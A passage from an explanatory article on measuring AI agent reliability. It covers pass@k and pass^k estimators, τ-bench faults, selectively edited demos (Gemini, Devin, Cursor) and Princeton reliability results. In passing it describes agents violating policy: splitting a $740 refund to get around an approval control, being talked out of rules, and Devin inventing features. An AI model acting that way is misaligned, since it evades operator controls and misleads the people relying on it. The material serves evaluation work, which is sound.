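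- A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden description of what the customer wants and what they will accept instead.
- The tools act on a database and always do the same thing when given the same input.
- When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the task allows. It also checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as a total. The run passes only if both are right.

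Some of the company's rules exist only in the written policy. The airline's booking tool, for example, may accept any number of bags the agent enters, even though the correct charge depends on the customer's membership and cabin class. τ-bench therefore mostly tests whether a model follows rules without a gateway like the one that blocks the refund agent's large payments.

In the original experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1. The customer wanted the same thing in every run but asked for it in different words. In these now outdated results, GPT-4o, the strongest agent tested, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but just under 25% of them eight times out of eight.

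Simulated customers also make mistakes, which probably caused some of that drop. Researchers later reviewed 150 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer, and found that the customer made an error critical to the task in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones. If such errors always spoiled the run and happened at random, even a perfect retail agent would pass eight runs in a row only 36% of the time. The original tests used an older model as the customer, so this figure can't be used to correct GPT-4o's score.

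### Wrong answer keys, and where the benchmark stands now

Some of the answer keys were wrong as well. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, describe an airline task about a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only after it changes or cancels the reservation. The customer wants neither, so the agent should not issue a certificate. The answer key required one for $150, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

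Princeton HAL publishes leaderboards for AI agents. Its *Benchmark* entry for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and it now uses the other 26 for its main results. The highest accuracy on its leaderboard is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26. In December 2025, Princeton HAL also removed all results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, because the examples given to that agent included tasks from the test.

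Faulty tasks affect the scores in different ways. If the answer key is wrong, a compliant agent fails every time, which lowers pass@1 and pass^8 by the same amount. If the task is ambiguous, the agent may pass in some runs and fail in others, which makes it look less consistent than it is.

The benchmark has had two successors. τ²-bench (June 2025) added telephone support, where the customer also has tools, such as the phone's settings. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, now marks it as saturated. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced the current version, released in March 2026. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, corrected many of the old tasks with help from Amazon and Anthropic. On the models that the maintainers reran, the corrections alone raised airline scores by about 14 to 20 percentage points, so a τ-bench score means little without the task version.

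Sierra also added banking tasks, in which an agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at launch passed about 25% of these tasks. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 38.1% on the banking tasks and 94.7% on the telephone-support tasks. A later section covers how recent models do when they have to pass every attempt.

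### Estimating both measures from a few runs

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on testing such models, traces it to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. It suits programming because a developer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that works.

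Testers don't know p, so they run the task N times and count the passes, c. They can then use c/N in place of p, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. For six passes in eight runs, this gives a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 0.42.

That estimate is too high on average. An unbiased estimate, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average, counts groups of different runs:

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (N choose k)

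pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b runs out of a. Eight runs contain 56 groups of three, and in 20 of those groups all three runs passed. The unbiased estimate of pass^3 is therefore 20/56, or 0.36. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one pass, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

The plug-in estimate is higher because it counts some runs more than once. Cubing 6/8 gives the chance of getting three passes when drawing three times from the eight runs and putting each run back before the next draw. A passing run can be drawn all three times and count as three successes, even though it happened once. Of the 512 possible sequences of three draws, 176 repeat a run, and 55% of those are all passes, compared with only 36% of the sequences with three different runs. Treating 1,000 replays of one robot script as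 1,000 trials is the same mistake on a larger scale.

The bias also follows from the shape of pᵏ, which curves upward when k is more than 1. A lucky test therefore raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky test lowers it. Suppose p is 0.75, so the true pass^3 is 0.42. A lucky tester who sees seven passes in eight runs will estimate 0.67, and an unlucky tester who sees five will estimate 0.24. These two estimates average 0.46. Over all possible results of eight runs, the plug-in estimate averages 0.47.

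The bias goes the other way for pass@k. Mark Chen and colleagues, who introduced the unbiased version in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), note that the plug-in estimate is consistently too low. Using plug-in estimates for both measures therefore overstates an agent's consistency and understates its ability to succeed by retrying.

The unbiased estimate of pass^k requires at least k runs of each task. For a single task, the estimate can be very rough. With eight runs and k = 8, it is 1 if every run passes and 0 if any run fails. Averaging the estimates over many tasks gives a more precise result.

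### Why the average must be taken task by task

To get pass^k for a whole benchmark, testers have to estimate it for each task and then average the results. They can't take the benchmark's overall pass@1 and raise it to the power k. The two refund agents from the start of this section show why:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task | 0.80 | over 0.99999 | 0.17 |
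| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the other 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Real agents fall in between. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of passing every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was actually more than ten times that, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others often.

With one run per task, both agents in the table would pass about 80 tasks out of 100. A second run of each task can distinguish them, because the first agent would pass both runs on about 64 tasks and the second on about 80.

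The two agents need different remedies. If, for example, the second agent always fails on refunds for opened software, the shop can send those requests to a person and let the agent handle the rest. The first agent can fail on any request, so the shop would need a control that covers all of them.

### Rerunning a few tasks many times

Repeated runs help measure how consistent an agent is on a given task, but they are much less useful for predicting how it will do on tasks outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how much each kind of repetition adds.

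Suppose a tester picks T tasks at random from the work an agent will do, runs each one N times and averages the pass rates. There are two reasons why another tester who did the same thing would get a different average:

- Chance in the runs: a task with success probability p gives a single pass-or-fail result with variance p(1 − p). Averaging N runs divides this by N, and averaging over T tasks divides it by T as well.
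- Chance in the choice of tasks: the other tester would pick different tasks, some easier and some harder. Even if both testers knew every p exactly, their averages would differ.

Let w be the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, and b the variance of p from one task to another. The variance of the tester's average is then:

variance = b/T + w/(T × N)

More runs shrink only the within-task part, w/(T × N). More tasks shrink both parts.

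Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft illustrate this with a simulation. They gave 20 imaginary tasks success probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 20 runs of each. The average pass rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073. A tester who treated the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks would wrongly get a standard error of 0.025, and a 95% interval of 43% to 53% instead of the correct one of about 34% to 63%.

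Random variation between runs of the same task contributes very little to the standard error here. On its own, it would give a standard error of 0.020, which is the right figure for someone who only wants to know how the agent does on those 20 tasks. For someone who wants to know about other tasks like them, unlimited extra runs would reduce the standard error only from 0.073 to about 0.071. The tester could have reduced it to 0.025 by using the same 400 runs on 400 different tasks.

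The same formula can be applied to a vendor who demonstrates a few tasks. The figures below assume that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation:

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, 10 runs each | 30 | 0.18 |
| 3 tasks, 1,000 runs each | 3,000 | 0.17 |
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 0.09 |

A vendor that runs three tasks 1,000 times each completes 100 times as many runs as one that runs 30 tasks once each, but learns less about how the agent will perform in use.

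When a control works most of the time, the danger is more often a rare kind of request, and a vendor who reruns only a $40 refund will never see it. Picking requests at random helps little if the vendor picks only three. If an agent always breaks the rule on 2% of requests and never on the rest, a sample of three has a 94% chance of missing that 2%. If it misses them, every task will have a pass rate of 100%, so the estimated standard error will be zero and the result will look perfectly precise.

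All of this assumes that the vendor picks tasks at random. If the vendor picks tasks it knows the agent can complete, the formula doesn't apply, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### A training gain that disappears at pass@20

Milletarì and Kundu also tested a real model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training that rewards success. They used Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 tasks in five areas of business. The model's pass@1 was higher after the training in every area, by 4 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support.

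The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. But the trained version had higher estimated pass^5 and pass^20. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, and did little to extend the range of tasks it could do.

This is a problem for anyone who judges agents by their best runs. A vendor who attempts each task 20 times and shows only the best attempt is in effect reporting pass@20. From those runs alone, a buyer couldn't tell the two versions apart, even though one fails noticeably less often in ordinary use.

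Some tasks also got worse even though the averages rose. In banking support, the area with the largest gain, the pass rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28. Some of those changes are noise, since only 46 of the 97 were statistically significant on their own. Still, a company that switches to a better model should check whether it breaks rules that the old one followed.

### When one success is enough

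Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on safety and policy for AI agents, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that researchers should rarely use pass@k for agents, because almost anything can get a good score with enough attempts. He compares an agent to a 20-sided die that succeeds on one number. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, even though it fails on 95% of rolls.

Brooker also objects that pass@k doesn't match how people judge the agents they use. Someone who has to ask ten times before the agent gets it right will think the agent is junk. Agents also do work with many steps, and people are satisfied only if all the steps succeed, so pass^k is the better measure.

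He makes an exception for simple tasks where a reliable program checks the results and no human has to wait or sort through failures. Each extra attempt then costs the same, while the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If a coding agent fixes a bug in 30% of its attempts, ten attempts will produce at least one fix 97% of the time, and good tests will identify it.

For agents that act on the world, the exception also requires that failed attempts do no harm. A developer can delete nine bad versions of a function, but the refund shop can't as easily recover money its agent has paid out. The shop could let the agent propose actions repeatedly and carry out only those that the control approves. The control is then the checker, so the safety of retries depends on how reliable it is. If it misses 5% of forbidden payments, independently each time, an agent that proposes ten of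 them will get at least one through about 40% of the time.

### When every attempt must succeed

Pass^k is the more suitable measure for a rule that has to hold every time, provided that "pass" means the agent complied with the rule. For example, if an agent resists a customer's attempt to get an unapproved refund 97% of the time, its pass^8 is 78%. A customer who tries eight times therefore has a 22% chance of getting the money, which is the customer's pass@8 because the customer needs to succeed only once.

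pass^k is about repeated attempts at the same task, however, and most of a shop's customers bring different ones. Take the agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. Its pass^8 is 80%, but if eight customers arrive with requests chosen at random, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.8⁸, or 17%. That is the same as for the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on everything. The violation rate in the live claim is simply one minus pass@1, measured on compliance and on a representative mix of requests. A buyer needs that number as well as pass^k.

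Depending on k, a ranking by pass^k can favor the agent that breaks the rule more often. Suppose that agent A complies with probability 0.9 on every task, while agent B always complies on 70% of tasks and never on the other 30%. A scores higher at k = 3 (0.73 to 0.70), but B scores higher at k = 4 (0.70 to 0.66), even though B breaks the rule three times as often.

The formula pᵏ also assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable in a benchmark that starts every run from the same database. In a real shop, an agent might keep notes from earlier conversations, and customers might repeat a trick that worked. Violations would then cluster, and pᵏ could be too high or too low. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work.

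The definition of a pass can matter more than the choice of k. τ-bench checks the final database and a few required facts, so an agent can change an order without asking the customer first and still pass. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models, including GPT-5, on τ-bench four times per task and had GPT-5 check the full transcripts against the company's policy. In retail, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79% and a pass^4 of 58%. But depending on the model and the type of task, 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes violated the policy. When Cao and colleagues excluded those runs from the successes, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%.

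Those figures make rule-breaking look more common than it was, because Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent left a customer's question unanswered or got a detail wrong in conversation. The judge was also one of the three models under test. A shop concerned about unapproved payments should count those payments directly.

It should also record the size of each failure, because pass^k counts all failures equally. An agent fails the run whether it forgets to give a customer a tracking number or refunds the wrong order. Ten unapproved refunds of $520 each would lower the refund agent's score far more than one of $52,000.

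## Selected and edited runs in agent showcases

Neither pass@1 nor pass^k means anything unless somebody counts the failed runs. When a company shows off an agent in a video or a blog post, viewers usually see a success and have to guess what came before it. A vendor can make the refund agent look better than it is in several ways:

- Choosing the best run: the vendor tries the $740 refund ten times and publishes the run in which the agent asked for approval.
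- Choosing the task: the vendor tries twenty kinds of request and films one that the agent always handles well.
- Cutting: the vendor removes a failed attempt, or a 40-minute wait, from the middle of a run.
- Unreported help: an employee tells the agent which form to file, or tidies up the customer's message before the agent reads it.
- Stopping at a good moment: the vendor keeps trying until a run looks right, or ends the recording before the agent can split the refund.

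The vendor could do all of this without lying. Rerunning the published task would expose a lucky run but not a carefully chosen task, because the agent would keep succeeding at it.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a video in which a person talks to its new Gemini model while drawing pictures, doing tricks and holding up objects. Gemini seems to watch and reply in real time. The video shows a model in conversation rather than an agent at work, but Google published an unusually full account of how it made the video, so the editing is easy to trace.

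BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares Google's video of Gemini with what happened. Gemini was given only still images and typed text. In the video, a person squeezes a rubber duck, and the squeak helps Gemini work out what the duck is made of. In reality, someone showed Gemini a photograph and typed that the duck squeaks. In the video, Gemini also appears to invent a geography game when it sees a map, but the prompt included the game's rules and examples of a right and a wrong guess.

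*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post Google published at the same time as the video, describes a trick in which a ball moves around under three cups. The prompt gave Gemini the ball's starting position, a notation for recording it ("empty, empty, ball") and two solved example swaps. Gemini then identified one more swap from still images and updated the ball's position correctly. Chen admits that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it, but gives no success rate. According to Assembly, a trade magazine, Google's researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together.

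In the note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, according to TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits*. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video to Fortune (2023) as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Gemini did write those responses. But viewers would expect Gemini to visually track a moving ball, and Google gave it still images and typed hints, which didn't test that ability.

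A US advertising watchdog later asked whether the video accurately showed Gemini's abilities and speed. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to unlist the video and that the watchdog didn't rule on the merits. People can still watch the video alongside the post that explains it.

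### Devin's freelance job and a month of ordinary work

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented Cognition's coding agent, Devin, through a series of short videos. One shows Devin doing a "real" job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

The client had asked for detailed instructions for running a computer vision model on an Amazon cloud machine. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition left that request out of Devin's prompt, gave it only the sentence before it and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code instead of instructions, and the errors it found and fixed were in a file it had created itself. One critic took the words "road damage", visible in the Upwork search box, as a sign that Cognition had searched for a suitable job. That is plausible but unproven, and 80 Level points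 out that promotional material often uses chosen examples.

The video also made the job look quick. A programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs did what the client wanted in about 30 minutes. Timestamps in Devin's chat ran over many hours and into the next day, according to a summary of the programmer's analysis posted on the forum Hacker News.

Wu's launch post also contains a much better measurement. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it was given without help. Another launch video on the same page shows Devin fixing a bug from SWE-bench, but someone who saw only that video would not learn that Devin failed at about 86% of such tasks.

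Ten months later, three people at Answer.AI, an AI research company, reported on a month of using Devin for their own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, list all 20 tasks they tried:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyzing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
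| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin succeeded at the team's first two tasks, copying data from one service to another and building a tracker for the positions of planets. If the team had stopped there, it could honestly have reported two successes out of two. Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks, and the code that came with it was not fully correct. Husain and colleagues couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, even when a new task resembled one that had. When they asked for something that a hosting service doesn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying to do it and made up features that didn't exist.

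Twenty tasks from one team are a small sample, and several involved software that few other companies use. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of programming work, a 15% success rate would have a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. Still, someone who ignored the launch videos and relied on the 13.86% figure would have had a fairly good idea of how the month would go.

Devin has changed a great deal since then, so these results are little evidence about the current version. But Cognition's advice to users still generalizes from one good run. Devin can now schedule its own recurring sessions, and Cognition suggests that users try a task once and, "if it goes well, tell Devin to keep doing it". An agent that fails in 20% of its runs has an 80% chance of passing that trial, and will then fail in 20% of its scheduled sessions.

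### Cursor's browser

On January 14, 2026, the coding-software company Cursor described an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Its CEO, Michael Truell, described the result less carefully. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes him as writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor" and saying that it had three million lines of code and its own JavaScript engine.

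Cursor had published the browser's code, so outsiders could check it. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code wouldn't compile into a working program. The attempt ended with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. Cursor's post included a video of the browser's output, but no build instructions and no version known to work. The critic conceded that the post never explicitly said the browser worked.

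Another number that circulated was much weaker evidence. A commenter on Hacker News found that only 247 of the project's 160,469 automated checks had succeeded, but explained that the checks were failing because the project had exceeded its spending limit, so the low success rate is almost no evidence about the code.

Within days, Cursor added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and got a browser that displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, with some obvious glitches. It isn't clear who got the code to compile. On the forum, embedding-shapes noticed that the names and email addresses attached to the latest changes kept switching, and suspected that someone had patched the code by hand. But Cursor's agents ran on several large machines, so the switching doesn't prove that a person was involved.

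Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, answered many of the questions in an interview. In the highlights, published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that Cursor built the browser to study how large numbers of agents work together and never meant it to be usable. JavaScript didn't work yet, and one of the agents had switched it off. The agents had also used other people's code for part of the page layout, because Lin's instructions didn't say which parts they should write themselves.

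Lin also said the system deliberately tolerated small errors, because agents would have to wait for one another if every change had to compile. The errors were soon fixed, but new ones appeared at a steady rate. With thousands of changes an hour, this could explain why embedding-shapes found no version that compiled, even if the agents were making progress.

According to Lin, nobody can help the agents by giving them new instructions during a run. "The only thing you can do is stop it", Lin said. But people still decide which runs to stop and which to write about. The project included several runs over about three weeks, and the week-long run was among the longest.

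The size of the code was a poor measure of success too. R&D World counted 3.16 million lines, but the count included third-party code, test files, the agents' working notes and generated documentation. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain a rival browser engine, agreed that the agents hadn't simply copied existing code. But in a comment quoted on Hacker News, he called the result a "uniquely bad design".

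Cursor was nevertheless right that agents could build a browser of sorts. Later that month, embedding-shapes built a simpler one, with 20,000 lines of code, in three days by directing a single agent. Willison (2026) wrote in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that he was impressed with it.

### How much a selected success is worth

Suppose a buyer sees an agent succeed once and wants to know whether it succeeds 95% of the time or 30%. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of seeing that success from an agent with a 95% success rate by the probability of seeing it from one with a 30% rate.

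If the vendor ran the task once and would have shown the result either way, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2 to 1. A buyer who started out undecided should now be 76% confident that this is the better agent.

If the vendor ran the task k times and showed a success, the buyer has learned only that at least one of the k attempts worked. The probability of that is pass@k, so the ratio becomes:

(1 − 0.05ᵏ) / (1 − 0.70ᵏ)

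| Attempts behind the success | Chance that the 95% agent has one to show | Chance that the 30% agent has one to show | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's confidence in the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 76% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 51% | 1.96 | 66% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 66% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

With ten attempts, the showcase provides almost no evidence of reliability, because either agent would nearly always succeed at least once. If the vendor keeps trying until the agent succeeds and doesn't disclose the number of attempts, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

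If the vendor also publishes the failures, the runs again help the buyer tell which agent is on show. Nine successes in ten attempts would favor the better agent by about 2,300 to 1. If the vendor stopped at the first success and disclosed that it came on the fourth attempt, the result would favor the worse agent by about 870 to 1. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the vendor didn't choose the task because it was easy.

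### When one success is enough

People usually defend showcases by saying they are meant to show what is possible. This is a good defense when the claim really is about what is possible, because one success in a hundred attempts is enough to support it.

For example, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner says the original had 535,496 lines and estimates that translating it would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation with Claude took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The post discloses at the top that Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and had access to a model that wasn't yet public.

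The program is in use, so readers don't have to take the result on trust. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's account. This is far better evidence than Cursor's browser provided in its first few days, because the Rust port does the old program's job for people who rely on it.

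Selection probably played a part here too. In May, when the new code already passed 99.8% of Bun's tests, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" of throwing it all away, as devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports. If that had happened, far fewer people would have heard about the port. This matters to a company that wants to know whether its own port will work, particularly if it lacks a test suite as thorough as Bun's, but it doesn't weaken the claim that an AI model can port a program of that size.

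### Why a control needs the opposite kind of claim

One successful run is enough to prove a capability claim, which requires only that at least one run succeeds. A claim about a control requires that violations almost never happen, but one clean run proves only that they don't happen every time.

Selection is also more misleading here. Suppose one control lets the agent break the rule in 0.1% of runs and another in 5%. Both produce mostly clean runs, so even an unselected clean run favors the better control by only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. A violation favors the worse control by 0.05/0.001, or 50 to 1. Nearly all the information is therefore in the violations, which a vendor would want to cut from a video.

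The standard of success also differs. A software port that passes 99.8% of its tests is almost finished, but a refund control with the same success rate allows two violations a day in a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day.

Selection is acceptable when the goal is to show that a control can fail. If a tester runs the refund agent 5,000 times and publishes the one run in which it split $740 into two payments, that run proves that the control can be bypassed. The other 4,999 runs matter only for estimating how often the agent bypasses it.

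### What a showcase should disclose

A vendor can still use a single run to explain how a control works, as long as readers get enough information to undo the selection:

- The number of attempts, including those from before the final version of the prompt. Without this, readers can't tell which row of the table above applies.
- The rule for choosing the tasks and the run, and whether the vendor set it before seeing the results. "Chosen at random" and "chosen because it shows the control well" are both honest answers, but only a random choice says anything about typical runs.
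- The failed runs, preferably in full. A count is enough to estimate a violation rate, but it doesn't show how serious the violations were.
- Every human intervention, such as hints in the prompt, changes to the customer's request, restarts and repairs made afterward. The prompts in Chen's post are a good model for this, though they belonged in the video.
- The model, its version and settings, the tools it could use, and the exact version of any code it produced. Cursor's post didn't name a working version, so embedding-shapes had to go back through 100 of them and still found none that compiled cleanly. The real running time belongs here too, if the vendor has sped up the recording.

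The refund vendor could put most of this in a caption: "We picked 400 of last month's requests at random and ran each one once, with no human help. The agent broke the rule in six. This video shows one of the 394 clean runs, and the other 399 transcripts are on our website." A buyer could then read the transcripts of the six runs in which the agent broke the rule.

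## How recent models score when every attempt must succeed

The refund video's caption lists six violations in 400 runs. The vendor might reply that the next model will have none. If so, a recording would no longer mislead anyone, because the agent would comply in every run. We can judge whether models are getting close to this by how they score when every attempt must succeed.

### Reliability rises more slowly than accuracy

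Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on two benchmarks. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known faults, and GAIA, 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. The first version of the paper, in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months.

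The paper has twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

- Consistency is about whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is about whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
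- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. The table uses current scores, averaged across the two benchmarks, from the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across all 15 agents |
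|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |

Accuracy is almost five times as high in the second column as in the first, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. Nearly four-fifths of that rise comes from predictability. Consistency hardly changes, and Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task.

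The slow rise is partly a result of the scale. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when a tool breaks, so its score can't grow fivefold. The GAIA results are harder to explain this way. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA.

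The tests may also overstate the agents' reliability in ordinary use, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, because models that support a temperature of zero ran at that setting.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In their view, an agent that works alone on high-stakes tasks needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stops mattering.

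### What outcome consistency counts

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k, but it gives the same credit for failing every time as for succeeding every time. The tester runs a task K times and calculates p̂, the share of runs that pass. The task's score is then:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. This formula corrects an earlier one, which divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the ratio from 1. The earlier formula used two different definitions of variance, one larger than the other by a factor of K/(K − 1). Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − K/(K − 1), or −1/(K − 1), whatever its success rate. With five runs that is −0.25, which the software then raised to zero.

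| Passes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score | Estimated pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original outcome consistency score was, in effect, the share of tasks that an agent either passed in every run or failed in every run. In March 2026, an agent with 32.1% accuracy had the second-highest score of the 13 agents on Princeton HAL's τ-bench page. Its score of 0.69 means that it got the same result in every run on 18 of the 26 tasks. With that accuracy, it can't have passed more than eight tasks in every run, so it must have failed at least ten in every run.

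The correction makes the scores smoother, but an agent that fails consistently still gets a high score. The least accurate agent in the current ranking has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth-highest of the 15, while GPT-5.5 has 0.71. An agent that broke the $500 rule in every run would get a perfect score if the tester counted compliance as the outcome. A buyer therefore needs to see the success rate alongside outcome consistency.

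Like the plug-in estimate of pass^k, the corrected score is too high on average when there are few runs. For a task with success probability p, the score over K runs averages (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that passes half the time should score 0, but it will average 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs it observed rather than to estimate the results of further runs.

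### Two OpenAI models on the same 26 tasks

Two of the dashboard's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give enough detail to work out roughly what happened on each task. The paper describes five runs per task, but the accuracy and consistency figures for these two models fit three runs per task, or 78 in all. On that assumption, the results were:

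| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 47 of 78 | 62 of 78 |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed in all three runs | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Runs with a rule violation | 4 | 5 |

The newer model is much better by the standard that matters to a customer, since it passed every attempt on about six more tasks. Outcome consistency barely reflects this improvement because most of the gain came from tasks that went from failing every attempt to passing every attempt, and both count as consistent. The number of tasks with mixed results stayed almost the same.

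Rule violations didn't fall either. GPT-4o checked each transcript for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. The difference between four and five runs is well within chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse, but the results do show that an agent can complete many more tasks without any visible drop in its violation rate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

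### Reworded requests and broken tools

A recorded run uses one wording of the request and, usually, tools that work. To see what happens when these change, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. In a separate test, they made tools and logins fail with 20% probability. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

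When tools failed, the five most accurate agents on the dashboard kept 95–100% of their accuracy, mostly by trying again or finding another way. They kept only 84–95% when instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading on GAIA can send the agent off on a different web search, with later steps building on the mistake, whereas τ-bench has so few valid sequences of actions that a misreading often leads to the same one.

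When the wording changed on τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 lost none, which is encouraging. But GPT-5.5's average score for robustness to rewording across both benchmarks is 0.95, which implies a score of about 0.90 on GAIA.

### Easy questions, 16 times in a row

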